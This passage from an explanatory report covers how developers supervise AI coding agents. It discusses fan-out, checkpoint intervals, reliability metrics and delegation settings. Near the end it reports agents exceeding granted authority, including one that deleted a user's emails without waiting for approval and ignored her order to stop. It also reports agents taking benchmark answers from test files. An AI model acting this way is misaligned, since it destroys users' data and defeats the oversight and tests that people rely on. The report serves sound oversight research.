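4. Review: compare the finished work with what the developer wanted.
5. Teach: send the agent a correction.
6. Manual fix: make the correction by hand, often because it's quicker than explaining it.
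7. Update assets: record a lesson in a file or an automatic check for future tasks.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's older theory of supervision treats checking the results as part of monitoring. These developers saw checking as a separate stage, because they found some mistakes only when they compared the finished work with what they had intended. The plan had left out some of their intentions, and the agent had filled the gaps by guessing.

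Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. In the first 30 they read, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review, 204 about planning and only 73 about monitoring. The counts show what developers discuss rather than how they spend their time, and the researchers had picked threads with many such passages. Still, the counts suggest that the intervention time in a fan-out estimate should include planning and review as well as answering questions.

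When planning and review time are included, a longer run doesn't necessarily let one person supervise more agents. If an agent works alone for an hour but needs 15 minutes of planning and 10 of review, its fan-out is 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, which is lower than for the agent that needs 5 minutes of help every 20. If an hour's work takes an hour to plan and review, the fan-out is 2.

The developers on Reddit had several ways to change this balance. Many planned more carefully so that agents could run longer and need fewer corrections. One wrote a one-line definition of "done" before each task, such as a test that had to pass and a file that the agent could change. Others had a second agent review the first one's work, ideally using a model from another company that would miss different mistakes. They also turned repeated instructions into code that the harness runs automatically, such as a test after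 every edit.

Some supervision was hard to hand over because developers read the code partly to maintain their own understanding of the program. One periodically rewrote a risky function by hand for the same reason. A developer who no longer understands the code needs longer to catch up at the next intervention, so reading less to save time may lower fan-out later. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these strategies improved the code or saved time overall.

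### A dashboard for several sessions

Better tools can reduce the delays from waiting and lost context. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which works alongside a developer's usual coding tools. Before the work begins, it looks for tasks that would change the same file or depend on each other's results, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. While the agents work, it summarises each session and shows all the sessions as cards on one screen. A card turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs an answer.

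They tested ParallelPilot in August 2026 with 16 developers from their company, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks, called tickets, in one app using ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes to complete six tickets in a second app using only GitHub Copilot. The researchers varied which tool came first and which app it was used on. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

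| | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

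Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and found the agents much easier to track. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

The rise from 2.31 to 3.25 agents is weak evidence of how many agents people can handle, because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three. The rate of work rose by more than the 41% increase in agents, so some of that gain probably came from better planning or shorter waits. The test can't show which part of the tool helped most.

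The developers also didn't have to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched an actual change, but didn't measure how well the code worked or how well the developers understood it. Review may be the slowest part of real supervision, so the gain could be much smaller in a full day's work. Long and colleagues add that 20 minutes is too short to show how much people forget about a session they have left.

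Some comments suggest that ParallelPilot made developers less careful. One developer described tending to keep moving forward and inspect the agents' work less deeply. Two said that switching between sessions normally forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. Developers did this less often when they had the summaries. ParallelPilot may therefore help developers intervene sooner but make the intervention itself harder.

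### Mental fatigue from supervising AI

People may not be able to sustain a tiring way of working, even if it goes well for 20 minutes. The best-known evidence on fatigue is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it, and those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

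In *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools but fell sharply among people who used four or more. Of the workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others.

Workers with brain fry also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, which draws on an interview with one of the researchers, defines major errors as those that affect safety or change an outcome. It says that brain fry "generates" the extra errors, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show that brain fry causes them. People in demanding jobs may use more AI,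 feel more tired and make more mistakes, whatever effect the AI has. Tired people may also remember more of their mistakes. BCG has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells advice on how companies should organise work around AI.

The peak at three tools refers to the number of products a person uses, which can differ from the number of agents they supervise. Someone who uses four chatbots may not supervise any agents, while a developer with a single coding tool may run eight. The three sessions that were most common among Long and colleagues' developers describe a habit, and the fan-out of 3 in the example above follows from the times chosen for it, so the match between these figures doesn't establish a limit of three agents. A team that wants to know its own limit would learn more by adding agents one at a time and counting how much correct, reviewed work it finishes each day.

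## Deciding how much to delegate

A developer delegating work to an agent has to choose how long a task to give it, how many tasks to leave pending, what it may do without asking, and how often to check its work. These settings can vary separately, although people often treat autonomy as one quantity. For example, one agent might read logs all night without being able to change a file, while another does the much riskier job of emailing customers but needs approval before sending each message.

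The model's time horizon limits how long a delegated task can be. The agent's scheduling and the supervisor's attention both limit how many tasks can be pending at once. For GLM-5.3, a fixed limit of two worked about as well as letting the model decide. Developers can put several easy items in one prompt, but fragile items often need separate prompts.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of autonomy is much older than language models. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described ten levels of automation for decisions and actions, based on a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978.

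| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
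| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

They also separated four functions that can each have a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Without asking anyone, the developer's assistant might search the disk for old sales exports and work out which ones nobody uses, but it would delete them only at level 5. To choose a level, they proposed looking first at its effects on the person, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. For risky decisions, they favoured automating the two information functions heavily and the choice of action only moderately.

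People who use coding agents already divide the functions in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

The scale describes one decision at a time. An agent may make hundreds in a run, so the developer also has to decide how many it can make between checks.

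### How often to check the work

Frequent checks take time, but if checks are rare, an early error can spoil a lot of later work. The best interval between checks can be calculated from a simple model. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard λ, the chance of an error at each step, and someone checks the work every m steps. Each check takes as long as c steps of the agent's work. If the check finds an error, the agent returns to the last good version and redoes the work from there.

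1. The chance that a stretch of m steps contains no error is e^(−λm).
2. The agent therefore needs e^(λm) attempts, on average, to pass the check.
3. Each attempt costs m + c, so the cost per finished step is

(1 + c/m) × e^(λm).

Longer stretches reduce the first factor and increase the second. The cost is lowest when m(m + c) = c/λ, which is close to

m = √(c/λ)

if a check costs much less than the stretch it covers. With a hazard of 1% per step and a check that costs four steps, the approximation gives 20 steps and the exact answer is 18.

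| Steps between checks | Chance that a stretch has no error | Cost per finished step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.55 |
| 18 | 84% | 1.46 |
| 50 | 61% | 1.78 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.83 |

Checking only at the end of a 100-step job costs nearly twice as much as checking every 18 steps. Any interval from 12 to 30 steps comes within 5% of the lowest cost, which helps because few developers know their agent's hazard precisely.

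In 1974, John Young derived a similar formula for how often a long computation should save its state, and engineers have used it since. Young's interval, √(2c/λ), is longer because a crash is obvious at once and loses, on average, half the work done between saves, whereas an agent's error may stay hidden until the next check.

*No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a model from researchers in Shenzhen that puts a checkpoint every 13 steps for an agent that gets 95% of steps right. Such an agent has a roughly even chance (51%) of completing 13 steps without an error, but a different interval may take less work overall. If a check takes as much work as four steps, the formula above gives an interval of seven steps. An interval of 13 would be best only if a check took as much work as 26 steps.

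The formula also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, failures are concentrated on particular tasks, and an agent may fail at the same point every time. A developer should therefore stop after two or three retries and look into the problem in person.

Load shortens the best interval between checks. If pending tasks or a cluttered context raise the hazard from 1% to 2% at every step, the interval falls from 18 steps to 12. It also falls to about 12 if the hazard starts at 1% after each check and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. With that rising hazard, checking only at the end of 100 steps would bring the total effort to about 420 times that of the work itself, because the agent would almost never finish all 100 steps without an error.

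The rising-hazard example assumes the agent starts fresh after each check. Zhao's arithmetic experiments suggest that starting fresh from a correct intermediate result can remove the added risk. If the agent continues in the same long context, the hazard may keep rising, and the checks should come closer together as the run goes on.

### When checks miss errors

Real checks miss some errors. Suppose each check catches 90% of faulty stretches and the agent has a hazard of 1% per step. About 18% of attempts at a 20-step stretch then contain an error. The check accepts all the correct attempts and a tenth of the faulty ones, so about 2% of accepted stretches are faulty. About 10% of finished 100-step jobs, which have five stretches each, therefore contain an error.

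| Share of faulty stretches that a check catches | Faulty jobs with a check every 20 steps | Faulty jobs with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 41% | 46% |
| 14% | 58% | 60% |
| No checks | 63% | 63% |

More frequent checks of the same quality hardly help. If checks catch 90% of errors, checking after every step would still leave errors in 9.6% of jobs. Reducing that figure requires better checks or a shorter job. With the same checks, about 2% of 20-step jobs would contain an error.

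The 14% row comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on code and approved or rejected each command the agent wanted to run. Once, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People and the check together would have stopped 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing to the check.

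The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with real projects. A dangerous command is also different from an ordinary mistake in the work. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many click through them by habit. They reject 39% of plans. A developer with limited attention may do better to focus on the plan than on each command.

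People can also agree with an agent without judging the matter independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This suggests that an expert's sign-off may be a weaker check than it appears, although the analysts weren't missing errors, since both options were reasonable.

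### Measuring reliability before delegating

To set sensible limits, a developer needs some idea of how the agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, whose measure of outcome consistency appeared earlier, divide reliability into four dimensions with 12 metrics in all. The table combines their definitions with the latest findings.

| | What it covers | Latest findings |
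|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar actions and cost about the same | Little progress, and smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Most models cope well with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes failures in some |
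| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence is more accurate, but often doesn't separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task unchanged and also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and faults injected into the tools. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was. They report safety separately from the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

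Predictability, which includes calibration and discrimination, matters most to someone deciding what to check. A calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the developer choose which results to check. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from two benchmarks, the most accurate of 15 agents completes 80% of tasks but has a discrimination of only 0.54.

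In the tracker, the team also corrected its earlier results. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that passed four runs out of five scored the same as one that passed three. The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA, one of the two benchmarks, from a file in the test environment or from copies on the web, and blocked access to both. The main conclusion still held, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Both models now have successors that the tracker doesn't cover.

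High consistency alone is no reason to trust an agent, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. A developer should choose the individual metrics that suit the job and look at them together with accuracy. Variety may even be desirable, for example, when the job is to suggest ideas.

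Rabanser and colleagues also recommend requiring more reliability from agents as their autonomy increases. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but it can't replace that person. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for this, because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own scores would reach perfect reliability in three years.

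To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Few teams can run that many tests for every kind of task, which is another reason to rely on checks and limited permissions.

A smaller test can still reveal weaknesses. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, altered requests and injected faults, and judged success by the final state of the system. For example, an agent asked to book Bob the cheapest flight passes if that flight has a confirmed reservation in his name, whatever steps the agent took. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests contained paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections, and to 84.0% when faults were also injected.

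ReliabilityBench is more useful as a method than as evidence about current agents. It covered 20 tasks with two runs per setting and tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gupta concludes that rate limits (rejections of requests that come too quickly) are the most harmful fault, but their results differed from those for a mixture of faults by only 2.5 points, or two runs out of 80. Gupta also advises expecting an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to succeed 70% to 80% of the time in real use, a larger drop than the experiments found.

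A developer could apply the same method to tasks from their own work. Because the method does not include load, the test should also run the tasks with other work pending and in a context as long as the agent will normally have.

### How much autonomy agents have now

Most people give agents short stretches of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

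Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The agent also limits its own autonomy. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

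In the later study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Experts' prompts averaged 12 actions and novices' averaged five. Checking after every ten actions would be only slightly less efficient than using the best interval in the earlier example. Letting the agent take 100 actions between checks would be inefficient unless its hazard was well below 1% or its own tests caught errors along the way.

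The heaviest users delegate far more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person over eight hours. These times are rough because a model estimated them. The top 1% of users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across parallel agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

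In OpenAI's research organisation, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The type of task matters as well as its length. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A single limit for all of a team's work will probably give agents too much freedom on some tasks and too little on others.

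### Matching the settings to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes choosing the delegation settings based on the properties of each task. It lists 11 properties, including how critical the task is, how uncertain its outcome is, and how much private information it requires. It treats the freedom to choose subtasks, the size of the goals and the kind of monitoring as separate choices. Monitoring can be continuous, at regular intervals or in response to particular events.

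Two of the properties bear directly on checks. A task is verifiable if someone can cheaply tell whether the result is right, and reversible if its effects can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues argue that highly verifiable tasks need little trust in the agent, while irreversible ones need stricter limits on its authority. The developer's jobs might have these settings:

| | Can the developer verify it? | Can the developer undo it? | Suitable settings |
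|---|---|---|---|
| Categorise 100 products | Software can count the rows, but a person has to judge the labels | Yes, with a copy of the file | Run to the end, then check a sample |
| Fix the bug | Largely, with good tests | Yes, with version control | Run until the tests pass, then review the changes |
| Delete old sales exports | Yes, from a list of files | Not without a backup | Ask first, or move the files to a temporary folder |

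Tomašev and colleagues recommend adjusting supervision as conditions change. Stable work can have fixed checkpoints, but in uncertain work the agent also needs a way to ask for help between them. They warn that a chain of agents can pass along a slightly wrong instruction because each one complies without questioning it. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of which rule a system should use to transfer authority during the work, and how to assign responsibility when a task passes through several agents.

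### The case for longer and shorter delegation

Growing time horizons are a reason to delegate for longer. If horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, limits that made sense in spring will be too strict by autumn. Anthropic argues that there is already a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 42 minutes of its longest turns, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans, and the agent fails half of the tasks of that length, a rate few users would accept.

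The checkpoint model suggests that job length and the interval between checks should grow at different rates. If the hazard per step halves, a job can be twice as long with about the same risk of an undetected error. But the best interval between checks grows by only about 41%, because it varies inversely with the square root of the hazard. At METR's pace, job length would double every 3.6 months and the interval roughly every seven, as long as a check still takes the time of the same number of agent steps. If agents get faster and people don't, each check takes the time of more agent steps, and the best interval grows more quickly.

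Supporters of longer delegation can also point out that constant manual approval gives little protection. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits when people use it more. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because people and the automated check judged the same commands.

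The case for shorter delegation rests on actions that nobody can undo. The checkpoint formula assumes that the agent can redo a bad stretch, and no later check can recall an email or restore a deleted file that had no backup. For these actions, a check has to come beforehand. It is worthwhile if

d × p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss in steps, d is the share of wrong actions that the check catches, and c is again the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assistant deletes the wrong exports, and recreating them would take 1,000 steps. A check that catches 89% of wrong deletions saves 17.8 steps on average and costs four. One that catches 13.6% saves only 2.7 steps, so it isn't worth the interruption, even though the deletion is just as dangerous.

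In a February study, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface to be irreversible. Even so, if such actions were spread evenly, 55% of runs with 100 actions would contain at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as customer service, where a developer can expect them.

Agents also sometimes exceed the authority users give them. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that this happened in 19.2% of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The article also describes a February 2026 incident in which an agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the instruction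 had apparently dropped out of the agent's context. It kept deleting emails after Yue messaged it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

Separating the settings resolves part of the disagreement. Longer horizons are a good reason to give agents longer tasks when the work is reversible and has reliable tests, but a weak reason to let them delete files or send payments unchecked. It is harder to say who or what should approve those actions. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems, but its testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking people less often won't be enough. Where possible, the developer should change the action itself so that mistakes can be undone. For example, if the assistant can only move old exports to a folder that the system empties after 30 days, someone can restore a wrongly deleted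 file in a few minutes, and nobody has to catch the mistake in advance.
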